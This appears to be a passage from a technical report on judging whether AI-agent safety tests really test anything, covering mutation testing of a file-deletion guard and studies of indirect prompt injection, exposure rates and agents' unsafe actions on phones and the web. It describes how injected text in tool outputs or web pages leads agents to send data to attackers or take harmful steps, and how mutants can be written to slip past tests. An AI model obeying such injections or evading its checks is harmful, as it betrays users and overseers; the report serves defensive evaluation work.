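The variable `deleted` holds the number of files deleted so far, and `resolve()` works out where a path really leads. The suite contains three tests, all with a scripted model:

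- The payroll test requests a deletion outside the workspace and asserts that the file still exists.
- The harmless-file test requests a deletion inside the workspace and asserts that the file is gone.
- The limit test requests 21 deletions inside the workspace and asserts that exactly one file is left.

The table compares this suite with one in which the payroll test no longer works.

| Change to the guard | All three tests work | Payroll test doesn't work |
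|---|---|---|
| Outside-path check deleted | killed | survives |
| `not` deleted, which inverts the condition | killed | killed |
| `.resolve()` deleted, so the guard ignores `..` | killed | survives |
| `deleted >= 20` becomes `deleted > 20` | killed | killed |
| `deleted >= 20` becomes `deleted > 19` | equivalent | equivalent |
| Mutation score | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

The last mutant is equivalent because a whole number is at least 20 exactly when it is greater than 19.

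The payroll test might have stopped working because the server skips it, because a mock replaces `check`, or because its assertion is inside a branch that depends on a renamed setting. The mutation score is the same in all three cases, but the coverage is not:

| State of the payroll test | Lines of the guard covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Rotten | 6 of 6 | 50% |
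| Skipped | 5 of 6 | 50% |
| Mocked | 5 of 6 | 50% |

The rotten test still sends the outside path through the real guard, so coverage stays at 100%. The skip and the mock each leave one line unexecuted. In a project of 6,000 lines, one unexecuted line lowers total coverage by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Even the lower score overstates how well the suite tests the guard. The harmless-file test kills the inverted-condition mutant because that mutant blocks permitted deletions, and the limit test kills the shifted-boundary mutant, but neither result is evidence that the guard stops outside-path deletions. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score because it shows that someone could remove the outside-path check without any test failing.

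Mutation testing also exposes a broken delete tool, which a vacuity check could not do by changing the formula. If the payroll test is the only test and the tool deletes nothing, the payroll file stays in place however the guard is changed, so the test passes every time and every mutant survives.

The mutants must run on the same servers as the ordinary suite, because the payroll test would kill its mutants on a developer's fully equipped laptop even if every server skips that test.

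Even a few mutants chosen by hand can be informative. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), which describes software that controls how agents use tools, disabled five of the software's protective mechanisms one at a time and ran 43 tests on each version. Bypassing the denial of requests made four tests fail, disabling the eligibility mechanism made 15 fail, and the other three changes made two or three fail each. The paper warns that so few mutants can't show that a suite is adequate, but argues that one test failing after a mechanism is removed is more informative than a large number of tests.

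### Removing a whole function

Ordinary mutation testing can require thousands of test runs. Niedermayr's team used a form that takes less computation, which removes the entire body of a method (a function that belongs to a class). If the method must return a value, the tool makes two mutants that return different fixed values, such as true and false. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails when its body is removed. *Descartes* (2018) presents a tool for this and describes a pseudo-tested method that took only two such mutants to detect, while an ordinary mutation tool made 45 mutants of the same method.

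In 14 open-source Java projects, Niedermayr and colleagues found that on average 11% of the methods run by unit tests, which check small pieces of code, were pseudo-tested. For system tests, which run the whole program and check the end result, the average was 35%, and in one project it was 71%. Much of the difference is probably because a system test runs many methods that have little effect on the result it checks. The payroll test is closer to a system test, because it runs the whole agent to check one function.

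Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the analysis on 21 Java projects. They found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods were pseudo-tested, or 9%, with a range of 1% to 46% between projects. Several of the tests passed vacuously:

- AuthZForce, a program that decides whether to grant access requests, contains a method that raises an error if a function receives fewer than two arguments. Six tests ran the method, but always with enough arguments, so the check never had anything to reject.
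- A test of Amazon's software kit for Java checked which security protocols a network connection enabled. The assertion was inside a mock connection, in the method that the program should call. When the researchers emptied the program's code, nothing called that method and the assertion never ran.
- A test in Apache Commons IO wrote data to two outputs at once and asserted that they matched. With the writing code removed, both outputs were empty, so they still matched.

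The Amazon and Apache developers accepted corrected tests. But when Vera-Pérez and colleagues discussed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. Many of the others were trivial, automatically generated or used only for debugging. Each method took about two minutes to discuss, so a team could check a list of safeguards this way quickly.

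Niedermayr and colleagues rated methods that validate input as low in severity because these methods have little influence on how a program runs. In the other study, AuthZForce's developers said that such methods were worth testing, however simple the code. For safety tests, the developers have the better argument, because a guard has no visible effect during ordinary use and Niedermayr's team would therefore rate most guards as unimportant.

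Removing whole method bodies can also fail to expose an empty safety test. Suppose the payroll test is skipped and a tool replaces `check` with a version that always returns "allowed". The limit test fails. If the replacement always returns "blocked", the harmless-file test fails. The tests have killed both mutants, although no test that runs checks the outside path. A method also counts as tested if only one of the two mutants is killed, so a guard can pass this analysis even if the tests only catch it blocking too much. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls such methods partially tested. For a guard, the mutant that always allows the request is the more important one to check.

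Ordinary mutants have the opposite weakness, because tests can detect many of them without an assertion. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe a method in jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, that had a mutation score of 100%. All 69 mutants crashed, and a crash fails any test that runs the code. Yet when the researchers removed the method's body, no test failed. A mutation report should therefore separate mutants detected by assertions from those detected by crashes. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, assertions detected all five mutants.

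### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Google has about two billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so testing mutants of the whole code base is impractical. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company reduced the work. When a developer submits a change for review, the system makes at most one mutant for each changed line that a test covers. The mutant can replace an arithmetic operator, a comparison or a logical connector, insert an operator such as a negation, or delete a block of statements. The system then shows some of the surviving mutants as comments in the code review.

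At first, Google's developers judged only 15% of the reported mutants to be productive. One unproductive mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which nobody would want a test to check. Over six years, the company used developers' feedback to build filters, and the productive share rose to 89%. The evaluation covered almost 17 million mutants, of which reviewers saw about 2 million. Google computes no overall mutation score, partly because of the computation required and partly because developers can't work out from a single number which test to write.

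Some of these savings would be risky for safety tests. The system doesn't mutate uncovered lines, so if a silent skip leaves the guard's blocking line uncovered, the code review shows no surviving mutant. The filters also exclude logging statements, and a monitor may raise its alarm through one. If a developer breaks the payroll test without changing the guard, the system won't mutate the guard. A nightly job that mutates every safeguard would cover these cases, and safeguards are usually a small part of the code.

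Meta starts from a particular concern instead of a code change. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that gives a language model an earlier privacy fault and asks it to plant a similar one in another class. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests. It then asks the model whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If the model answers no, ACH asks it to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

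ACH examined 10,795 classes and produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests failed to catch. The model classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent, and ACH generated 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, but of the tests they rated, they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Most of the tests were useful for other reasons, even though the prompt was about a specific harm.

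Of the 571 tests that ACH generated, 277 added no line coverage, so Meta's earlier tool, TestGen-LLM, would have discarded them. When Foster and colleagues compared the two systems, TestGen-LLM's tests killed 2.4% of the mutants and ACH's killed 15%.

Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. In many cases, the model had added a comment marking a bug but left the code unchanged. These comments also made equivalence harder for the model to detect, and it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Removing the comments and discarding identical copies beforehand raised that to 96%. ACH's engineers never see an equivalent mutant, because they review only tests that have killed a mutant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this avoids the problem, although the system still wastes computing time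 trying to kill equivalent mutants.

### Mutants written to evade the tests

A language model can write mutants that are more likely to escape the existing tests if it sees those tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python functions with their tests and asked for a subtle fault that the tests would miss. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the fault was real. On 164 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 12.2% when it could not see the tests. Mutmut, a common tool that applies fixed rules, met the same standard with 4.4% of its mutants.

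The better success rate can make up for the model's slower speed. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took far longer than mutmut to make each mutant, but on these problems it needed 37 seconds per verified fault, compared with 54 for mutmut. One of the researchers also examined 65 mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro that even the hidden tests had missed, and found that 49 were real faults and only nine were equivalent to the original code.

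This method suits safeguards well. A team could show a model the delete guard and its tests, and ask for a version that lets some outside path through but still passes every test. Each success would point to a missing test. But the functions in the study were short and self-contained, and a guard that depends on a sandbox and a tool may be harder to evade.

Whether mutants resemble real faults is a separate question. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model examples of similar bugs and trained it further on realistic mutants. They compared its mutants with 1,991 real bugs in Java programs by measuring whether tests that reveal a real bug also detect the mutants. The detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods based on language models.

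A stricter measure compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on the real bug, and equals 1 if they are the same. The average was only 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the earlier methods. So the mutants were good at showing whether a suite would notice a bug, but they usually did not behave exactly like the bug. Mutants also can't show that a safeguard was never written. If the agent can delete files through a shell command that bypasses the guard, changing the guard's code won't reveal that gap.

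### How well do agents' tests kill mutants?

Mutation scores show the quality of agent-written tests more clearly than counts of weak assertions do. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write tests from a specification. Most models' tests had validity scores of 88% to 96%, but the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, had a mutation score of only 55.5%. The other agents in the main comparison scored below 40%.

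Human-written tests are not necessarily better than AI-written ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), human-written suites had an average mutation score of 57%, compared with 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor and 55% for Codex. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) found that Claude's tests were broadly comparable to human-written ones on four measures, two of them based on mutants.

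*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* also reports a vacuous test rate, which appears to be the share of tests that still pass when a stub replaces the code. The rate was about 14% for Claude, Cursor and human authors, and 8% for Codex. Claude's suites killed the most mutants but had about the same share of vacuous tests as the human-written ones. The mutation score covers the whole suite, so a vacuous test doesn't lower it if other tests kill the mutants it misses. To find vacuous tests, a team needs to record which tests fail on each mutant. A safety test that fails on none of the mutants of its safeguard is probably vacuous.

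Telling a model which mutants survived makes its tests much stronger. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for four Python modules, then gave it the surviving mutants and asked for tests to kill them. Over up to four rounds, with five repetitions per module, the new tests killed an average of 78% of the survivors, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 59% to 94%. The new tests still need review, because a model can kill a mutant by asserting a detail that doesn't matter.

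### When the result varies from run to run

With a live model, a test can by chance fail on the original program or pass on a mutant, so one failure isn't enough to count a mutant as killed. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each test three times and takes a majority vote. This is simple but can miss serious faults. If removing a guard leads to a harmful deletion in 30% of runs, the deletion will occur in at least two of three runs only about 22% of the time, so the mutant usually survives.

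Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, use a statistical test instead. They planted faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One fault weakened the mask that hides later words from the model, so some of those words became visible during training. The researchers trained the clean and faulty versions five times each, using the same five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. This gave five pairs of runs that differed only in the planted fault.

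The test for whether a mutant is killed uses how much worse the faulty version performed in each of five pairs. If the fault has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs are equally likely. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose total is at least as large as the observed one. If the faulty version loses 2.1, 0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, no other pattern gives as large a total, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the mutant counts as killed.

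If the last difference has the opposite sign, two of the 32 patterns give a total at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the mutant survives. With five pairs, a mutant is killed only if the faulty version does worse every time. Four pairs would not be enough, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16.

The test killed 1,598 of 1,955 mutants (82%) of encoder models, used here to classify text, and 1,180 of 2,141 mutants (55%) of decoder models, which predict the next word. If none of the 4,096 faults had had any effect, the test would still have killed about 128 mutants by chance. Jahan and colleagues also compared pairs of clean runs to estimate how often the test flags ordinary variation as a fault. The benchmark took 54,850 training runs and about 27,000 GPU-hours, far more than most teams could use to check their tests.

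A surviving mutant is much weaker evidence than a killed one. A fault that makes the model worse in 80% of pairs makes it worse in all five pairs only about a third of the time. Jahan and colleagues discarded the survivors instead of treating them as harmless.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials show no significant difference from the original, and leaves equivalent mutants out of the score. In safety tests, this rule can hide a vacuous pass. If the agent never asks to delete an outside file, it behaves the same with and without the guard, so the method would drop the one mutant that would have exposed the problem. When removing a safeguard makes no significant difference, a team should count the mutant as surviving unless it has separately shown that the safeguard is redundant.

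For the delete guard, a scripted model avoids most of these difficulties. If a live agent requests the outside deletion in 30% of trials, all five runs without the guard will contain the request only about 0.2% of the time, so the statistical test will almost never detect the removal. With a scripted model, a single run shows whether the test fails. Statistical killing is more useful when the fault is in the model itself, which no script can replace. For tests of a model's own behaviour, running the evaluation on a deliberately unsafe model is the equivalent of removing the guard.

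## Did the AI system ever meet the hazard it was tested on?

A scripted model can force a request through a guard, but it can't replace the real model in a test of the model's own behaviour. In such a test, the tester plants a hazard and lets the agent work. A common hazard is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent might read, such as an email or a web page. The trial usually counts as safe if the agent doesn't do what the attacker wanted. An agent that never opens the email therefore gets the same mark as one that reads the instruction and ignores it.

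Exposure is the event that the system under test actually meets the planted hazard. If the harm can't occur without exposure, the result of an evaluation is a product of two rates:

share of trials with harm = share of trials with exposure × share of exposed trials with harm

The last term is a conditional rate, computed only over the trials in which the precondition was met. The share of harmful trials can be low because either factor is low.

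Including runs where the agent never met the hazard can greatly lower the measured rate of unsafe behaviour. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) recorded whether injected text reached the agent in 33,814 runs, and it did in only 53.4% of them. The unsafe behaviour occurred in 20.4% of the runs where the agent received the text and 0.2% of the runs where it didn't. The rate over all runs is about 11%, roughly half the rate in runs where the agent received the text.

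### One hazard at five depths

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured what happens when the hazard comes later in a task. The study used 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each designed to take three tool calls in sequence. In each trial, the output of one tool contained an injection, and the depth was that tool's position in the sequence. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted every task once at each depth. An attack succeeded if the agent passed the attacker's target, such as an email address, to a tool that takes an action.

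The table adds conditional rates with 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples and counts of zero.

| Depth | Attacks that succeeded | Trials that never reached the hazard | Successes among exposed trials | 95% interval for the conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 44% to 84% |
| 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 25% to 84% |
| 3 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 8% to 64% |
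| 4 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 16 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0% to 49% |
| 5 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 19 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0% to 79% |

Most of the fall in the success rate, from 60% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 2, came from fewer agents being exposed to the injection, so the success rates alone overstate how much better the model resists later injections. If the agents exposed at depth 2 had followed the injection as often as those exposed at depth 1, the success rate would have been 7/20 × 12/18, or 23%, so lost exposure alone would have removed 37 of the 40 percentage points. Exposure still accounts for about 31 points if the change in how often exposed agents followed the injection is counted first. In one task, the user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent answered from the calendar without opening the contact list that contained the injection.

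Rashidi also attributes the later falls to lost exposure, but the same number of trials, seven, reached the hazard at depth 2 and at depth 3. The fall from 20% to 10% between those depths comes entirely from two fewer successes among the exposed trials, which could easily be chance.

Depths 4 and 5 lie outside the normal sequence, because no task needs more than three tools. An agent could get that far only by making extra calls, which happened in four trials at depth 4 and one at depth 5. For zero events in n trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

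upper limit = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

This gives 16% for 20 trials, which Rashidi reports as the limit at both depths. That limit applies to how often the attack succeeds across these tasks, but not to how the model responds to an injection at depth 5, where the sample is a single trial and the limit is 79%. A model that followed such injections three times out of four could easily have produced no successes in one trial. Even 40 exposed runs without a success leave a limit of 8.8%, the limit *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports for its own tests.

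### Why exposure varies

In the same tests, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at any depth, but at depth 1 the model made no tool call in nine of the 20 trials. In one of these, it answered the question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar. The nine included all four data-deletion tasks, so the study provides no evidence of how the model handles injections in them. The model also skipped its tools in nine of 20 tasks when there was no injection, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini, so skipping them was probably its usual behavior rather than a response to the attack.

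Rashidi predicts that attacks on Haiku would succeed almost as often as on GPT-4o-mini if a deployment required Haiku to use its tools. The other 11 trials at depth 1 make that unlikely, because Haiku called a tool in all of them and never followed the injection. If attacks succeeded in 67% of the trials where Haiku called a tool, as they did with GPT-4o-mini, the chance of all 11 failing would be about 1 in 177,000. Haiku's resistance seems real, but 11 trials are still consistent with an attack success rate of up to 26%.

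If a turn limit ends a trial before the agent can reach the hazard, the agent is never exposed to it. In Rashidi's study, limits of three, five and seven turns gave almost identical results because the agents usually finished within three calls. With longer tasks, a tester would need to record which trials ran out of turns. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. The published results of those 79 don't show how many agents were still running at each attempt.

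Longer tasks can also contain more hazards. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures risk by the number of safety-critical opportunities, the moments at which an agent could break a safety rule, rather than the number of conversation turns. Suppose the chance of a violation is 2% at each opportunity, independently of the others. A task with 50 opportunities then has a 64% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A 200-turn conversation with no such opportunity has no chance of one, so completing it safely gives no evidence of how the agent handles the rule.

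Newer models may reach hazards that older ones missed. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents had to find a web page that contained an injection and then carry out a task on the local machine. The table shows four of Anthropic's models, each starting from the beginning of the task.

| Model | Failed to reach the page | Attacks that succeeded | Successes among the remaining trials |
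|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 50 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 46 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same overall rate for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the page in 15 of its 25 harmless trials. Opus 4.6 found the page in every trial, and it identified the injection as an attack in all 25 of its harmless ones. The overall rate rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 partly because Opus 4.5 navigated better. The conditional rate also rose, partly because Opus 4.5 more often completed the attacks it attempted. All the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks on which earlier attacks had succeeded most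 often.

### When non-exposure is real protection

A developer could reply that an agent that never opens a malicious page is safe from it, whatever the reason. This is correct for estimating harm in use if deployment resembles the test in its tasks, tools, turn limits, model version and placement of hazards. A deployer then needs the failure rate across all test runs, because the rate among only the runs where the agent met the hazard would exaggerate the danger.

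Some safeguards reduce a model's exposure to a hazard. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that removes suspicious pages from search results before a language model reads them. With one standard search method, the filter cut the share of cases in which the planted page reached the model's top ten results from 94% to 16%, with almost no loss of search quality. In a smaller follow-up, 104 planted pages reached the model's search results without the filter and 21 with it. But Zhou and colleagues could not confirm any successful attacks in either condition, so they do not claim that the filter lowers attack success.

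The follow-up also shows that exposure depends on which component is under test. The filter examined all 104 pages, so every case tested it, but with the filter on, only 21 cases could test how the model responds to an injection.

Protection is less reliable when an agent misses a hazard by chance rather than by design, because attackers can choose where to put their text. *WebTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on browser agents, defines a location's encounter rate as the share of attack-free runs that visit it. In its test environments, some locations had a rate of 100%, and dozens had a rate of at least 10%. In Rashidi's study, a hazard at depth 2 usually went unread, but attacks succeeded at some depth in 15 of the 20 tasks. Rashidi calculates that an attacker who planted the text in every tool's output could succeed in 75% of tasks. Nobody has tested that estimate, and several injections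 in one run might make the agent more likely to treat them as an attack.

Deployed agents also meet hazards that a benchmark leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities and compared them with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases. The benchmark's cases all involved an attacker and covered three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. In 92 of the registry's records, a safety failure occurred without an attacker. A low exposure rate in InjecAgent therefore wouldn't show how often a deployed agent meets hazards on the other nine surfaces. The registry can't show how common each kind of failure is either, because it depends on what people disclose.

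A defence can also prevent exposure by disrupting the agent's work. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. In 13% to 16% of the runs they examined with Progent on, the agent never saw the planted text because blocked actions had diverted it from its task. Progent also lowered the average share of tasks completed in runs without any attack from 95% to 75%. An evaluation that reported only attack results would count the agent's failures to do its job as protection by Progent.

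### Exposed trials are not a random sample

Conditional rates exclude trials in which the hazard never arose, but the remaining trials may differ from those excluded. In Rashidi's study, the agent could often answer after one call, except in tasks where it had to find a file and then read it. Three of the four successful attacks at depth 2 were in these file tasks. The conditional rates of 67% and 57% therefore come from different mixtures of tasks. Within the four file tasks, successful attacks rose from two at depth 1 to three at depth 2.

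Rashidi suggests that an agent may resist later injections better because it has already read several harmless outputs, but acknowledges that selection could produce the same pattern. Adding neutral text before an early injection would help separate the two explanations, because every task could then reach the injection.

A safeguard can also change which trials reach the hazard. Suppose that 100 trials without a safeguard all reach the hazard and 30 end in harm. A warning then makes the agent stop early in 60 trials, ten of which would have ended in harm. The other 40 reach the hazard and 20 end in harm. The warning reduces the number of harmful trials from 30 to 20, but the rate of harm among trials that reach the hazard rises from 30% to 50%. Someone who saw only that rate would conclude that the warning made the agent less safe. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of trials,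 the number that reached the hazard and the number that ended in harm, and compare versions on the same tasks.

### Finding exposure in the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need to examine an agent's inputs, actions and outputs as well as its score. Using logs from τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average rate of solving a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Safety scores have the same limitation as these ability scores, because a harmless outcome doesn't show what the agent read.

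Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing the question the analysis should answer, confirming that the log contains the necessary information, checking the labels against human judgement, and measuring how the labels relate to the outcomes. To measure exposure, the log needs to show what the model received, which can differ from what the tool returned. DRIFT, one defence in the study by Zhang and colleagues, removes suspicious text from the tool's output before the model receives it. It completely removed more than half of the planted items, so a log of tool outputs would greatly overstate how often the model was exposed.

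Using language models to judge long logs costs money, and the judges can make mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than performing the task. Injections are easier still to find, because the tester can search the model's input for the planted text without a judge. A hazard that appears only in a screenshot, such as a warning half hidden behind another window, may still need a judge.

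Indirect signs of exposure are less reliable. Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, so an agent that called the first tool twice would count as having reached the second. In one trial, an agent skipped ahead and met the hazard at depth 3 on its second call. A software fault also kept the injection from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and depth. Rashidi found and fixed the fault, but counting calls could not have revealed it. The exposure figures in the depth table are therefore estimates.

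Evaluations of web agents often record how far an attack progressed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses page addresses, agent actions and server logs to determine whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful step. But an agent reaches that page only after being lured there, so an agent that never arrives may have resisted the lure or never seen it.

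A system can also be exposed to planted content without engaging with it. In each of four categories of attack in *ANGLER* (2026) that altered the web environment, such as pop-ups, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. The models may have resisted these attacks or failed to notice them. Direct prompt injections still succeeded against each model about a third of the time.

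Testers can avoid some of this ambiguity by giving a separate label to harmless runs in which the system is confirmed to have met the hazard. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs. By one of its two scoring methods, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal, and in another 21.6% the attacker's content reached the model but the attack met neither the full nor the partial criterion for success. Without a separate label, that 21.6% would look the same as runs in which the model never received the content.

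### Making sure the agent meets the hazard

A tester can start the trial at the point where the agent meets the hazard. Liao and colleagues introduced this option after GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection. The tester uses prepared actions to open the page, and the agent takes over from there. On the 50 high-risk tasks, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when the agent started on that page and 50% of the time when it started from the beginning of the task.

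The gap isn't always due to navigation. Liao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Operator with its requests for confirmation approved automatically. When it started at the page containing the injection, attacks failed in only three of the 50 tasks. When it started from the beginning, it failed to reach the page in 11 tasks and ignored the injection in another 16. Part of this difference may come from choosing tasks on which attacks had already worked. An agent may also respond differently after finding the page on its own, because it has earlier work to continue. A trial that starts at the hazard is good evidence of what can go wrong there, but may not give an accurate failure rate.

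Testers can instead put the hazard where the task requires the agent to look. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the tool calls that solve each task, so testers can put an attacker's text in data that those calls will read. The agent sees the text only if it makes those calls, and the models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. *OSGuard* reduces that problem by adding hazards only to tasks that the agent has already completed without them.

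Zhang and colleagues put the attack text in a source that the agent must process, such as the buyer's evidence in a refund dispute, and still check the logs for runs where the text is absent. One hazard in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* does not need this check. It is an error message sent in reply to the agent's own request, so it appears in every run.

These designs measure how an agent responds to a hazard but not how likely it is to meet one. If attacks succeed in 20% of exposed trials and the agent visits the affected page in 10% of its ordinary runs, attacks should succeed in about 2% of ordinary runs. *WebTrap* measures the two rates separately, so a deployer can replace the benchmark's encounter rate with one from its own logs. The deployer needs to measure that rate again whenever the model or its tools change.

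## Is a harmless outcome a sign of safety or of inability?

An agent that meets a hazard and causes no harm may have chosen the safe action or been unable to carry out the harmful one. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to download a song, and the app shows a page selling a subscription. The agent should ask before it spends the user's money. If it taps an empty part of the screen instead, the user pays nothing, and the agent passes a test that checks only for a payment. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce PhoneSafety, a benchmark that distinguishes the two cases.

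### Three outcomes instead of two

To build the benchmark, people carried out tasks on real Android phones, using more than 130 Chinese apps. Tang and colleagues then chose 700 moments at which the next action decides whether the interaction stays safe. Depending on the moment, the agent should refuse a harmful instruction, confirm a payment with the user, decline an unnecessary permission or close a deceptive pop-up. The agent receives the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and outputs one action. Each trial starts at the hazard, so an agent cannot produce a harmless outcome by failing to reach it.

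Every moment has a reference safe action and a reference unsafe action. The scoring software compares the agent's action with both, and a tap counts as a match only if it lands close enough to the right button. If the action matches neither, the agent has failed to do anything useful. It may have tapped elsewhere, scrolled when it should have pressed a button or produced an unreadable command. For N moments, the rates are:

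safe rate = N(safe) / N

unsafe rate = N(unsafe) / N

no-useful-action rate = N(neither) / N

conditional safety = N(safe) / (N(safe) + N(unsafe))

The first three rates add up to 1. A test that looks only for harm reports 1 minus the unsafe rate, which is the safe rate plus the no-useful-action rate. Conditional safety leaves out the moments when the agent did nothing useful.

The table shows results for eight agents on the 684 moments that the software could score. The "ordinary tasks" column gives each agent's score on a separate set of everyday phone actions, and the "harmless" column is 100% minus the unsafe rate.

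| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Harmless | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
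| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 58.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action at 65 of 684 moments, so the other 619 outcomes (90.5%) were harmless. It ranks second by that measure, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it chose the safe action at only 130 moments (19.0%) and did nothing useful at the remaining 489 (71.5%), so nearly four in five of its harmless outcomes came from a failure to act. When it did take a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time.

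Even that last figure combines different situations. The published rates imply that AutoGLM responded safely to harmful instructions 31 times and unsafely 64 times. In all other situations combined, it acted safely 99 times and unsafely once. The scoring rules explain part of this difference. When the agent should stop, any readable action that continues the task counts as unsafe, even a badly aimed tap. When it should ask the user, it can do so without finding a button. Conditional safety is more informative when testers report it separately for each type of hazard.

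### Does the third outcome measure ability?

An agent's action could match neither reference for reasons other than inability, so Tang and colleagues compared the results with the agents' ordinary task scores. Agents with higher scores took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, at many more of the moments, with a correlation of 0.906 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The correlation between ordinary task scores and conditional safety was only 0.239, and Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

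That contrast depends on AutoGLM, whose ordinary score is far below the others. Without it, the correlations computed from the same table are 0.79 and 0.71. Among the other seven agents, the more able ones tended to act more often and to choose more safely, but seven are too few to settle the question.

Tang and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the screenshot from the input of five models on about 200 of the moments. The average no-useful-action rate rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. On a test that measured only harm, the models' average score would have risen from 87.0% to 95.9%, even though their average safe rate fell from about 52% to 19%.

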